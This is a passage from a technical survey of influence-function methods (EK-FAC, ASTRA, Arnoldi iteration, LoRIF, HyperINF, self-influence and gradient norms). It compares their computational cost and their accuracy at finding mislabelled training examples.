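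We can infer little about the actual error from this bound. Both inverses have eigenvalues between 0 and $1/\lambda$, so their difference cannot exceed $1/\lambda$, however large the layer is. This simpler bound is always tighter. Kwon and colleagues say their bound may be pessimistic, but *HyperINF* cites the bound's quadratic growth as a reason to expect large errors on large models.

Experiments with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method for fine-tuning large models, provide the better evidence that layer size matters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product $BA$ of two small trainable matrices. If $W$ is d by d, $B$ is d by r and $A$ is r by d, where the rank r is a small number such as 4 or 16. RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, has d = 1,024. With r = 16, each small matrix has 16,384 entries, and the fine-tuned model in *HyperINF* has 1.6 million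 trainable parameters in total.

Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ranks 1, 2 and 4 and compared DataInf's scores with those from the exact inverse of the damped blocks. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose. On a dataset of paraphrased sentences at rank 1, the correlation with the exact scores was 0.64 for DataInf, 0.50 for plain gradient dot products and 0.45 for LiSSA with ten steps. DataInf's scores were therefore still far from the exact ones, even with very small layers.

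### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the structure of a linear layer's gradient. Suppose the layer maps an input vector $h$ of width $d_{\text{in}}$ to an output of width $d_{\text{out}}$, and let $\delta$ be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix is then $\delta h^{\top}$, so $d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}}$ numbers determine all $m=d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ of its entries.

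Each entry of the layer's curvature block is an average, over the training data, of a product of two entries of $h$ and two entries of $\delta$. An older method, K-FAC, replaces the average of this product with the product of two averages. The block then depends only on two small matrices:

$$A=\frac1n\sum_i h_ih_i^{\top},\qquad B=\frac1n\sum_i\delta_i\delta_i^{\top}.$$

Together they have $d_{\text{in}}^2+d_{\text{out}}^2$ entries, whereas the full block has $m^2$. Write $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ for the matrices whose columns are their eigenvectors. To apply the damped inverse to a vector $u$, arrange it as a $d_{\text{out}}$-by-$d_{\text{in}}$ matrix $U$ and proceed as follows:

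1. Rotate it into the eigenvectors' coordinates by computing $Q_B^{\top}UQ_A$.
2. Divide each entry by its eigenvalue plus $\lambda$.
3. Rotate back by multiplying by $Q_B$ on the left and $Q_A^{\top}$ on the right.

Each rotation consists of two matrix multiplications, with $d_{\text{out}}^2d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}d_{\text{in}}^2$ operations. The whole product therefore takes about $2m(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$.

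In K-FAC, the eigenvalues in step 2 are products of an eigenvalue of $A$ and an eigenvalue of $B$. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) instead measures each one as the average squared entry of the gradients in the rotated coordinates. George and colleagues developed this correction, EK-FAC, for training networks. They proved that no other eigenvalues in these coordinates bring the approximation closer to the full block, so EK-FAC is always at least as close as K-FAC. They caution that a closer matrix does not guarantee a more accurate product with the inverse.

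The upfront work has three parts:

- Forming $A$ and $B$ takes $n(d_{\text{in}}^2+d_{\text{out}}^2)$ operations.
- The two eigendecompositions take on the order of $d_{\text{in}}^3+d_{\text{out}}^3$.
- Measuring the eigenvalues takes $n(d_{\text{in}}^2+d_{\text{out}}^2+m)$, because one can rotate $h$ and $\delta$ separately before multiplying them.

These counts assume one pair of $h$ and $\delta$ per example. In a language model every token contributes a pair, and in a convolutional layer every image position does, so the counts rise accordingly.

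A layer that is 1,024 wide on both sides has about a million weights. Inverting its full block would take 13 days at a trillion operations per second, but the two eigendecompositions take only about 2 billion operations, times a modest constant. For the last layer of the ResNet-34, with widths 512 and 10, the upfront work is about 26.6 billion operations. Nearly all of these go into averaging over the 50,000 images, and less than 1% go into the eigendecompositions. Each later product takes 5.3 million operations, about a fifth as many as a solve with the factored Hessian.

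EK-FAC stores the two sets of eigenvectors and the m corrected eigenvalues. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) calculates this storage for the layers of a language model. The stored values take up 3 times as much space as the weights in a square attention layer, and 5.25 times as much in a layer that expands or contracts the width by a factor of four.

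The error comes from treating the layers as independent of each other and $h$ and $\delta$ as independent within each layer. Convolutional layers require additional assumptions about how image positions relate. More data makes the estimates of $A$ and $B$ less noisy but does not correct any of these assumptions.

Kwon and colleagues also argue that EK-FAC may not apply to LoRA or transformer models, because the gradients of these models may not have the required product form. This objection seems too strong, since each LoRA matrix is a linear layer and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applies EK-FAC to transformers.

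### ASTRA

ASTRA, the preconditioned solver of Wang and colleagues, removes EK-FAC's systematic error by correcting its answer step by step. Let $E$ be the EK-FAC approximation, with its own damping $\lambda'$. Starting from EK-FAC's answer, each step computes

$$w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,(E+\lambda' I)^{-1}\Big(\big(\tilde H_t+\lambda I\big)w_{t-1}-u\Big),$$

where $\tilde H_t$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a random batch. The expression in the large brackets is the amount by which the current answer fails to solve the system. If $E$ were exact and the batch contained all the data, a single step with $\eta=1$ would give the solution.

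In the reported runs, ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a step size of 0.01 worked in all of them. The best step size for the plain series ranged from 0.01 to 1, depending on the dataset.

Wang and colleagues estimate that each step takes order bp operations. This excludes the EK-FAC product, which takes $2(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ operations per parameter. In a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, that is about 4,100 operations per parameter, more than the Hessian-vector product takes unless the batch contains thousands of examples or tokens. A solve with s steps takes about $s\big(bm+2m(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})\big)$ operations for each layer, in addition to EK-FAC's upfront computation.

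The remaining error depends on the number of steps and the batch noise, so a user can reduce it with more computation. Wang and colleagues tested the scores by retraining on random halves of the training set and correlating the predicted outcomes with the actual ones. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC reached a correlation of 0.25, whereas ASTRA reached 0.6 with scores averaged over several trained models. A higher correlation on this test does not necessarily mean that the scores rank mislabelled examples better.

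The same paper explains that stopping the plain series after $s$ steps of size $\eta$ has roughly the same effect as raising the damping by $1/(\eta s)$, because directions of low curvature converge last. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the extra damping is 0.1, ten times what Koh and Liang chose. Wang and colleagues also restricted the scores to directions above various curvature thresholds, and the correlation with retraining fell when they left out the flatter directions.

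### Arnoldi iteration

That result is a problem for methods that keep only the directions of highest curvature. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, find those directions with Arnoldi iteration, a standard algorithm for approximating a large matrix's dominant eigenvectors. It runs as follows:

1. Start from a random vector of length p.
2. Multiply the latest vector by the Hessian, using a Hessian-vector product on a batch of b examples.
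3. Subtract the components that lie along all the earlier vectors, and scale the result to length 1.
4. After s repetitions, find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the s-by-s matrix of coefficients from step 3.
5. Keep the k eigenvalues $\mu_j$ that are largest in absolute value, and convert their eigenvectors into directions $e_j$ in the full parameter space.

Repeated multiplication by the Hessian magnifies the directions with large eigenvalues, so the algorithm finds those first. The influence score then becomes

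$$I(i,j)\approx-\sum_{l=1}^{k}\frac{(u_j^{\top}e_l)(e_l^{\top}g_i)}{\mu_l}.$$

The upfront work is sbp operations for the Hessian-vector products, about s²p for the subtractions and skp for the conversion. Schioppa and colleagues used s = 200 and b = 512. With those settings and k = 10, the last-layer example needs 0.74 billion operations, less than the upfront work of EK-FAC. On larger models, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, from 353 seconds for a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters to 15 hours for an image model with 300 million.

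The algorithm has to hold all s vectors while it runs. For the 300-million-parameter model, 200 vectors at four bytes per number take 240 gigabytes. Afterwards, it has to keep only k of them, which take 12 gigabytes for k = 10.

Once a user has projected every gradient onto the k directions, each pairwise score takes k operations instead of p. In the last-layer example with k = 10, the projections and all 500 million scores together take about 8 billion operations, compared with 2.6 trillion for full-length dot products. Aggregated scores save much less, because they need only one dot product per training example. Schioppa and colleagues compute the projections with forward differentiation, which gives the dot product of a gradient with a fixed direction without storing the gradient. Each direction requires a separate calculation, so the time grows with k.

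The weakness of the method is that Arnoldi iteration discards the directions to which the inverse Hessian gives the most weight. Suppose three directions have curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the damping is 0.1, and both gradients have a component of 1 in each direction. The directions then contribute 0.01, 0.91 and 9.09 to the size of the score. Keeping only the two directions of highest curvature preserves 9% of the total.

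Schioppa and colleagues give two arguments for this choice. They prove that omitting directions of low curvature changes the value of the quadratic function behind the influence formula only slightly. They also show that noise in the estimated Hessian affects the variance of the solution in proportion to $1/\mu^2$, so the flattest directions are the least reliable. A small change in the function's value can still mean a large change in the solution, which limits the first argument. The second is more persuasive for label checking, where a stable, truncated score may rank examples better than a noisy but faithful one. In their experiment on a small network, truncated scores retrieved wrong labels better than scores from the exact Hessian once k was large enough.

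*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* found, however, that Arnoldi iteration approximated the influence formula poorly. On a small language model, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with those from conjugate gradients, compared with 0.61 for EK-FAC and 0.22 for plain gradient dot products.

### Keeping the discarded directions in LoRIF

A low-dimensional method does not have to give the remaining directions a weight of zero. *LoRIF*, from 2026, first projects each layer's gradients to D random dimensions and then finds the k strongest directions in the projected training gradients. With those directions as the columns of $V$ and the corresponding squared singular values $\sigma_j^2$, its approximate inverse is

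$$\frac1\lambda I-V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lambda(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)}\right)V^{\top}.$$

The low-rank inverse follows from the Woodbury identity, which extends the Sherman-Morrison formula to several directions at once. A retained direction with curvature $\sigma_j^2$ gets weight $1/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the damping, the same as in the full inverse. Every other direction gets $1/\lambda$, which is accurate if its curvature is well below $\lambda$. If no directions are retained ($k = 0$), the method reduces to a plain dot product of gradients.

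Forming and inverting the projected matrix directly would take about nD² + D³ operations and require storing D² numbers in memory. *LoRIF* keeps only k directions, which reduces the work to order nDk, plus a smaller term for reconstructing the stored gradients, and the memory to order Dk. For a layer of the language model GPT-2 small with D of about 147,000, the full matrix needs 87 gigabytes, while keeping D/16 directions needs 5.4 gigabytes. In experiments on that model, the correlation with retraining approached that of the full inverse when k was much smaller than D.

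LoRIF also stores each projected gradient as the product of two thin matrices. With 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, this compression and the smaller inverse together cut the query time from 211 seconds to 7, mostly because less data had to be read. The errors come from the random projection, the compressed gradients and the directions in which the inverse is left at $1/\lambda$. A user can reduce each of them by using more memory.

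### HyperINF

For LoRA models, *HyperINF* uses a curvature matrix whose size does not depend on the rank r. It averages the d-by-d matrices $G_iG_i^{\top}$, where $G_i$ is the gradient of a d-by-r LoRA matrix, and uses the same inverse for all r columns. Flattening each gradient into a vector would instead give a curvature block with rd rows and columns. At r = 16, the smaller matrix has 1/256 as many entries as the full block, so for RoBERTa-large it takes up 4 megabytes instead of about 1 gigabyte.

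The method then inverts the damped matrix $M$ with Schulz's iteration, which uses only matrix multiplications:

$$X_{t+1}=X_t(2I-MX_t).$$

Let $R_t=I-MX_t$ be the error at step $t$. Substituting the update gives $R_{t+1}=R_t^2$, so the error shrinks very quickly once it is below 1. Suppose the condition number is 10,000 and $X_0$ is the identity divided by the largest eigenvalue of $M$. In the flattest direction, the error starts at 0.9999. Sixteen steps raise it to the power 65,536, which reduces it to about 0.001. The plain series behind LiSSA would need about 46,000 steps to reduce the same error to 0.01.

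Each step takes two multiplications of d-by-d matrices, or 2d³ operations. *HyperINF* uses 25 steps in its label experiments, so the inversion takes about 50d³ operations, far more than the roughly d³ of a direct inversion. The choice makes sense only because graphics processors multiply matrices so quickly. Forming the average beforehand takes nrd² operations. With d = 1,024, r = 16 and n = 4,500 training examples, one LoRA matrix needs about 75 billion operations for the average and 54 billion for the inversion. DataInf would need about 0.3 billion in total. Applying the stored inverse to each further query takes rd² operations.

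In a test on random matrices, Schulz's iteration reached a low error at every size, while LiSSA's error usually diverged. The comparison is unfair to LiSSA because the version described in *HyperINF* has no step size. Without one, the series diverges whenever an eigenvalue exceeds 2, and eigenvalues that large are expected in the random matrices with many more dimensions than samples.

Schulz's iteration adds almost no error, so the accuracy depends on the smaller matrix. The justification for using that matrix assumes that the r columns of each gradient are independent, have the same distribution and average to zero. Independence can't hold exactly, because the gradient for a single token is a product $\delta h^{\top}$, whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. The formula needs only the weaker condition that different columns are uncorrelated and equally variable, which may be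 roughly true. Under K-FAC's assumptions, HyperINF amounts to K-FAC with the r-by-r factor replaced by a multiple of the identity. Keeping that factor would add only about r³ operations to the inversion, so the simplification saves little computation.

### When the upfront work pays off

The table lists the leading terms for one layer with m parameters or, for Arnoldi iteration, the whole model. These terms exclude the dot products with the training gradients. Here s is the number of steps each method takes.

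| Method | Upfront operations | Each further solve | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | $nm$ | $2nm$ | $n$ squared lengths |
| EK-FAC | $n(2d_{\text{in}}^2+2d_{\text{out}}^2+m)+d_{\text{in}}^3+d_{\text{out}}^3$ | $2m(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ | $d_{\text{in}}^2+d_{\text{out}}^2+m$ |
| ASTRA | same as EK-FAC | $s\big(bm+2m(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})\big)$ | same as EK-FAC |
| Arnoldi | $sbp+s^2p+skp$ | $2kp$ | $kp$ |
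| HyperINF | $nrd^2+2sd^3$ | $rd^2$ | $d^2$ |

All of these methods except DataInf do most of their work before the first query. Aggregated scores require only one query, so they benefit little from this upfront work. For the last layer of the ResNet-34, it takes about 106 solves before EK-FAC needs fewer operations than LiSSA with 50,000 single-example products. Estimating the curvature from 5,000 images instead of 50,000 would lower that number to about 11.

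Measured times show a similar pattern. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* reports upfront and per-query times for a language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters, where each query scores 500 training sequences. The totals below are calculated from those times.

| Method | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | 25 hours |
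| LiSSA | 1.3 hours | 12.5 hours | 125 hours |
| EK-FAC | 1.2 hours | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Arnoldi | 3.4 hours | 4.0 hours | 9.9 hours |

EK-FAC takes less total time than conjugate gradients from the fifth query onward, and slightly less than LiSSA even for a single query. The implementations clearly affect these numbers, because EK-FAC took 3.6 seconds per query and a plain gradient dot product took 5.8 seconds, although EK-FAC does strictly more arithmetic.

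A single pass with aggregated scores also requires at least enough compute to calculate the training gradients. The same paper puts this at about one epoch of training for the whole dataset. Searches for influential text can avoid much of this computation by first selecting passages that resemble the query, but label checking has to score every example. If the gradients take hours, EK-FAC's accuracy may justify spending an hour fitting it, even though it saves no time.

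Self-influence treats every training example as its own query. Schioppa and colleagues used it to filter 100 million German-English sentence pairs. Arnoldi iteration took 139 minutes upfront, and scoring then ran at 2.2 million pairs per hour, or about 45 hours for the full set. The upfront work was therefore about 5% of the total, even though they cleaned the data only once.

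## Scoring each example against itself (self-influence)

The self-influence of a training example is its influence on its own loss. Without the minus sign, the score is

$$S_i=g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

Removing the example and retraining would raise its own loss by about $S_i/n$.

### Why wrong labels score high, and what else does

A model can usually predict an example's correct label from other, similar examples, so removing that example from training changes the prediction little. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "chair", no similar photograph supports that label, and the model can fit it only by memorising the image. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses this example to explain the memorisation score that Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020. The score is how much more likely a model is to predict an example's recorded label when that example is in the training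 set. Measuring it requires retraining, whereas self-influence estimates a similar effect from one trained model. *Integrated Influence* (2025) adds that random labelling errors also differ from one another, so they don't support each other either.

A very simple model shows which other examples score high. Suppose that 1,000 training examples fall into groups, and the model predicts a number for each group by taking the group's average. With half the squared error as the loss, an example in a group of size $m$ has the score

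$$S_i=\frac{n}{m}\,r_i^2,$$

where $r_i$ is the difference between its recorded value and the group's average.

| Example | Group size | $r_i$ | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common | 100 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, common | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| Correct, rare | 5 | 0.3 | 18 |
| Wrong, but half the group shares the error | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The isolated wrong value scores eleven times as high as a typical correct one in the same group. The correct example in the group of five scores even higher, because few other examples help determine its prediction.

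Real datasets contain many such false alarms. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, say that ambiguous, unusual and difficult examples are likely to score high, as mislabelled ones are. Kwon and colleagues also warn that correctly labelled examples near the boundary between two classes can have a large influence. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the handwritten digits in the original MNIST dataset by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous, but did not count the two groups separately.

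The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, in which an error scores low because other examples repeat it. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found that, in a small language model, near-duplicates greatly reduce self-influence, even for text that the model can almost reproduce. Self-influence could therefore miss the errors of an annotator who makes the same mistake on many similar images.

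Self-influence needs no validation set with trusted labels, but the choice of model still matters, because a model trained on wrong labels may already have learned some of them. For their noisiest dataset, Bejan and colleagues took the curvature directions from a model trained on cleaner data. They did not determine how much this choice affects the scores.

### One solve for every example

A generic solver has to run n times to compute self-influence for n examples, because each score is quadratic in the gradient. Aggregated scores need only one solve because the gradients can be summed first. For self-influence, solving with the sum of two gradients, $g_1+g_2$, gives $S_1+S_2+2g_1^{\top}H^{-1}g_2$, which mixes the two scores with a cross term.

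With LiSSA, scoring every training example against itself takes $n\cdot sbp+np$ operations. This is of order np if sb is constant, but of order n²p if each solve uses n examples (sb = n), in which case doubling the training set quadruples the work. In the last-layer example (n = 50,000 and p = 5,120), np is 256 million, but the total is 1.3 trillion with sb = 5,000 and 12.8 trillion with sb = n.

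### DataInf's self-score

DataInf has a closed form, but this does not remove the dependence on every pair of training examples. Replacing the average validation gradient in its formula with $g_i$ gives, for one layer,

$$S_i\approx\frac1\lambda\left(\lVert g_i\rVert^2-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{(g_j^{\top}g_i)^2}{\lambda+\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\right).$$

Each score contains n dot products, so all n scores take n²p operations over all layers, again 12.8 trillion in the example. Since $g_j^{\top}g_i$ equals $g_i^{\top}g_j$, a program can halve this number.

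The alternative is to form one matrix for the layer:

$$C=\frac1n\sum_j\frac{g_jg_j^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert g_j\rVert^2},\qquad S_i\approx\frac1\lambda\big(\lVert g_i\rVert^2-g_i^{\top}Cg_i\big).$$

Forming $C$ takes np² operations, or 1.3 trillion, and evaluating the n scores takes about as many again. This route needs fewer operations than the pairwise one if the layer has fewer than n/2 parameters. With 4,500 training examples, that limit is 2,250 parameters, so the pairwise route needs fewer operations for a LoRA matrix with 4,096 parameters.

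Once a user has computed $C$, however, DataInf loses most of its advantage. Averaging the matrices $g_jg_j^{\top}$ without DataInf's weights takes the same np² operations, and inverting the damped average exactly adds only p³, or 134 billion operations. Exact inversion therefore takes about 5% more computation in total and avoids the error that DataInf introduces by averaging inverses.

Chhabra and colleagues list self-influence as taking on the order of np operations with both LiSSA and DataInf. LiSSA reaches that order if sb is constant. DataInf's formula needs a further shortcut to reach it, such as averaging over a fixed number q of sampled examples instead of all n, which takes about nqp operations.

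### Reusing one inverse

The number of operations comes much closer to np if all n scores share an inverse that is easy to apply. EK-FAC provides one for a linear layer with input $h_i$ and output derivatives $\delta_i$. The score needs only the squared entries of the gradient in the rotated coordinates, so there is no need to rotate back:

1. Rotate the two vectors separately, computing $\alpha=Q_B^{\top}\delta_i$ and $\beta=Q_A^{\top}h_i$. This takes $d_{\text{out}}^2+d_{\text{in}}^2$ operations.
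2. Add up $\alpha_a^2\beta_b^2/(\Lambda_{ab}+\lambda)$ over all pairs of entries, where $\Lambda_{ab}$ is the corrected eigenvalue. With the reciprocals stored, this takes about one operation per parameter.

A layer with equal input and output widths therefore needs about three operations per parameter. The last layer of the ResNet-34 has unequal widths, 512 and 10, so it needs about 52. This is still about a hundredth of the work of applying the full inverse to each gradient.

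With Arnoldi iteration, the score is $\sum_l(e_l^{\top}g_i)^2/\mu_l$, summed over the k retained directions. Projecting all the gradients takes nkp operations, and computing the scores from those projections takes only nk more. Some retained eigenvalues $\mu_l$ can be negative, and their terms then lower the score, sometimes below zero.

Random projection works in a similar way. TRAK, an attribution method, multiplies every gradient by a random matrix to reduce it to k dimensions, then uses the inverse of a damped k-by-k matrix built from the projected gradients. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* that one can compute the product of this inverse with each projected training gradient in advance. Each self-influence score is then a single dot product of length k. With a dense random matrix, the projection takes nkp operations and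 the curvature calculations take order nk² + k³.

Computing only the scores that the ranking uses is also important. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) obtained self-influence by computing TRAK scores for all pairs of training examples and taking the diagonal. With 50,000 examples, the full table has 2.5 billion entries, but label checking uses only the 50,000 on the diagonal.

The next table compares the options for the last-layer example. The Arnoldi row assumes 200 iterations on batches of 512 images, and no row includes the work of computing the gradients.

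| Calculation | Upfront operations | Operations to score all examples |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, sb = n | none | 12.8 trillion |
| DataInf, pair by pair | 256 million | 12.8 trillion |
| DataInf, matrix formed once | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Exact inverse | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| EK-FAC | 27 billion | 13 billion |
| Arnoldi, k = 30 | 0.8 billion | 7.7 billion |
| Identity matrix | none | 256 million |

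### The squared gradient norm

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix reduces self-influence to the squared length of the gradient:

$$S_i=g_i^{\top}g_i=\lVert g_i\rVert^2.$$

This takes exactly np operations if the gradients are available. One version of Chhabra and colleagues' outlier gradient analysis uses the same quantity, because it removes the examples with the largest gradient norms.

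Leaving out the Hessian changes the ranking as well as the amount of computation. In the model of group averages, the squared norm is $r_i^2$. The isolated wrong value scores 1 and the rare correct example only 0.09, so the false alarm disappears. But if a group contains just two examples, one with the correct value 0 and one with the wrong value 1, their average is 0.5. Each then has a squared norm of 0.25, well below that of the isolated error in the large group. With the Hessian, both would score 125, so a reviewer would notice the error, along with the correct example in the same group.

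### Computing norms without storing gradients

Training software normally adds up the gradients of a whole batch during the backward pass, so it doesn't provide the separate gradients. Running the examples one at a time would provide them, but graphics processors are much slower without batches. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, showed how to get every norm from a single batched pass. The gradient of a linear layer is the product $\delta_ih_i^{\top}$, and its squared length is

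$$\lVert\delta_ih_i^{\top}\rVert^2=\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2\,\lVert h_i\rVert^2.$$

The forward pass computes $h_i$, and the backward pass computes $\delta_i$. The program multiplies their squared lengths in each layer and sums the products over the layers. In a layer of width d, this takes about 2d operations per example, compared with d² for computing the gradient. For the last layer of the ResNet-34, the total falls from 256 million operations to 26 million. If the software averages the loss over a batch of b examples, the user must multiply each squared gradient norm by b² to undo the averaging.

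The same factorisation reduces the work in DataInf's pairwise formula, because the dot product of two gradients is $(\delta_i^{\top}\delta_j)(h_i^{\top}h_j)$. Each pair takes 522 operations instead of 5,120, and the total falls from 12.8 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

Language models need a longer formula because each of the T tokens in a text contributes its own product to the gradient. The squared norm is then a sum over pairs of tokens:

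$$\lVert g_i\rVert^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=1}^{T}(\delta_t^{\top}\delta_{t'})(h_t^{\top}h_{t'}).$$

This calculation, often called the ghost norm, is widely used in differentially private training, which limits the size of each example's gradient to protect personal data. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022) compares the operations and memory it needs with those needed to form each gradient. By the operation counts used here, the ghost norm takes $T^2(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ operations and stores $2T^2$ numbers per example, while forming the gradient takes $Td_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ operations and stores $d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ numbers. For a layer that is 1,024 wide on both sides, the ghost norm needs fewer operations for texts under 512 tokens and less memory for texts of up to 724. For a text of 4,096 tokens, it needs 32 times as much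 memory as the gradient.

*Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) extends the ghost norm to convolutional layers, where image positions take the place of tokens. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) describes a mixed version that uses the less demanding of the two calculations in each layer.

A program can also compute each example's gradient during the backward pass, record its norm, add the gradient to the batch total and discard it. In *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024) found that this almost always takes fewer operations than the ghost norm, except for very short texts in small models. However, it moves more data than the ghost norm when the model is large and the texts are short, so it may not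 run faster even when it takes fewer operations.

Adding up the layers' squared norms works only if the layers have separate parameters. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that the ghost norm relies on this kind of independence. Some language models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. That matrix's gradient is a sum $a+b$ of the contributions from its two uses. Its squared norm is $\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2+2a^{\top}b$, so a program that leaves out the last term gets the wrong score.

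### Adding up several checkpoints

Earlier checkpoints can still contain the signal of a wrong label that the network has learned by the end of training. Adding up the squared norms over c checkpoints gives

$$S_i=\sum_{t=1}^{c}\lVert\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta_t)\rVert^2,$$

which is the self-influence version of gradient tracing, apart from the weights given to the checkpoints. It takes cnp operations with explicit gradients, and c forward and backward passes over the training set. The user also has to store c copies of the model, or about 84 megabytes each for the ResNet-34. With three checkpoints, the last-layer example needs 768 million operations. *Data Cartography for Detecting Memorization Hotspots and Guiding Data Interventions* (2025) considers a sum over every training step and proposes a cheaper substitute because the full sum is costly for deep models.

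The choice of checkpoints also affects the scores. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) used a different influence estimate to follow one passage through three epochs of training GPT-2, a small language model. After the first epoch, a related passage about the history of war had more influence on a copy of the original passage than the original did, but after the second and third epochs the original had the most influence.

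### Stability between training runs

Inspecting the top of the list would make little sense if the ranking depended mostly on the random details of one training run. Earlier researchers had found that influence on separate test examples was very unstable between training runs. Bejan and colleagues examined whether self-influence was too.

They trained each model twice, changing the batch size, data order and starting parameters. One model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries paired with Wikipedia passages. The other translated German into English after training on ParaCrawl, a very noisy collection of 100 million sentence pairs from the web. The table shows the rank correlation between the two runs and the share of the top 10% of examples common to both, which would be 10% by chance.

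| Layers and method | Questions: correlation | Questions: shared top 10% | Translation: correlation | Translation: shared top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layers, Arnoldi | 0.78 | 78% | 0.73 | 41% |
| First layers, gradient tracing | 0.94 | 80% | 0.87 | 63% |
| Last layers, Arnoldi | 0.93 | 88% | 0.73 | 51% |
| Last layers, gradient tracing | 0.95 | 87% | 0.90 | 65% |
| All layers, Arnoldi | 0.80 | 78% | 0.77 | 45% |

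Self-influence was far more stable than influence on separate test examples, for which the earlier work had found rank correlations below 0.07 and at most 33% overlap in the top 10%. Bejan and colleagues say that overlap is lower on ParaCrawl because more than 90% of the data is noise, which makes being in the top 10% less meaningful. The settings of the Arnoldi method hardly mattered; increasing the number of retained directions from 30 to 100 gave a correlation of 0.99 with the original ranking.

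Changing the model had a larger effect. The correlation for the last layers fell to 0.43 between question-answering models with 220 million and 770 million parameters, and to 0.29 when the attention mechanism changed. The correlations for the first layers were higher, at 0.63 and 0.59. A self-influence ranking therefore depends on the kind of model used as well as on the dataset.

A stable ranking can still be a poor detector. Bejan and colleagues shuffled 10% of the answers in Natural Questions and ranked the examples by self-influence computed from the last layers. The top 20% of the ranking contained only 29% of the shuffled answers, but the top 30% contained 94%. Natural errors were harder to detect. Among 205 examples that experts had checked, none of those with wrong labels appeared in the top 20%, and most were in the middle or lower part of the ranking. The sample is small, but the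 result is a reason to distrust detection rates measured only on random label flips.

Filtering had mixed effects too. Keeping only the 10% of ParaCrawl with the lowest scores raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 21.4 to 30.5. On Natural Questions, removing the 10% with the highest scores slightly reduced accuracy on test questions of the same kind. Sampling less often from harmful parts of the ranking, instead of deleting a fixed share, did slightly better than sampling all the data equally.

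Later work suggests that influence scores in general are less stable. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST digits twice, swapping only the order of two training examples. One of the two had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. The sets of examples selected by influence functions, TRAK and gradient tracing also overlapped little across several runs. Their framework measures influence on a test example, so this result does not directly contradict the stability of self-influence. They also used a stricter measure of overlap, which divides the number of shared examples by the number that appear in at least one of the sets. On that measure, the 78% overlap in the question-answering experiment would be 0.64.

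Panda and colleagues proposed a more stable score that compares gradient similarities for training batches with and without a given example. They tested self-influence on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed. Their method found more wrong labels than influence functions (by an average of 3.8%) and TRAK (by an average of 13.9%), but its advantage over gradient tracing, which uses gradients alone, was only 0.05%.

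## Methods that leave out the Hessian

Gradient tracing avoids the Hessian by following the training process instead of analysing the finished model. It tracks the loss on a validation example from step to step and attributes each change to the training examples used in that step. Some other methods keep the influence formula but replace the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. Others identify unusual gradients without using validation data.

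### Gradient tracing

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced the method as TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Suppose each training step uses one example. A step on example $i$ changes the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\,g_i(\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Let $L_j$ be the loss on validation example $j$. The ideal score is the total drop in $L_j$ over the steps that used example $i$. The ideal scores of all training examples add up to the drop in $L_j$ over the whole of training.

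A first-order expansion estimates the drop from one step:

$$L_j(\theta_t)-L_j(\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,u_j(\theta_t)^{\top}g_i(\theta_t).$$

On a network with 240,000 parameters trained on handwritten digits, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.978. A step on a batch of b examples moves along their average gradient, so each example gets 1/b of the estimated drop. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the original assumption of single-example batches and plain gradient descent unrealistic. With Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each entry of the gradient, the dot product would need the same rescaling.

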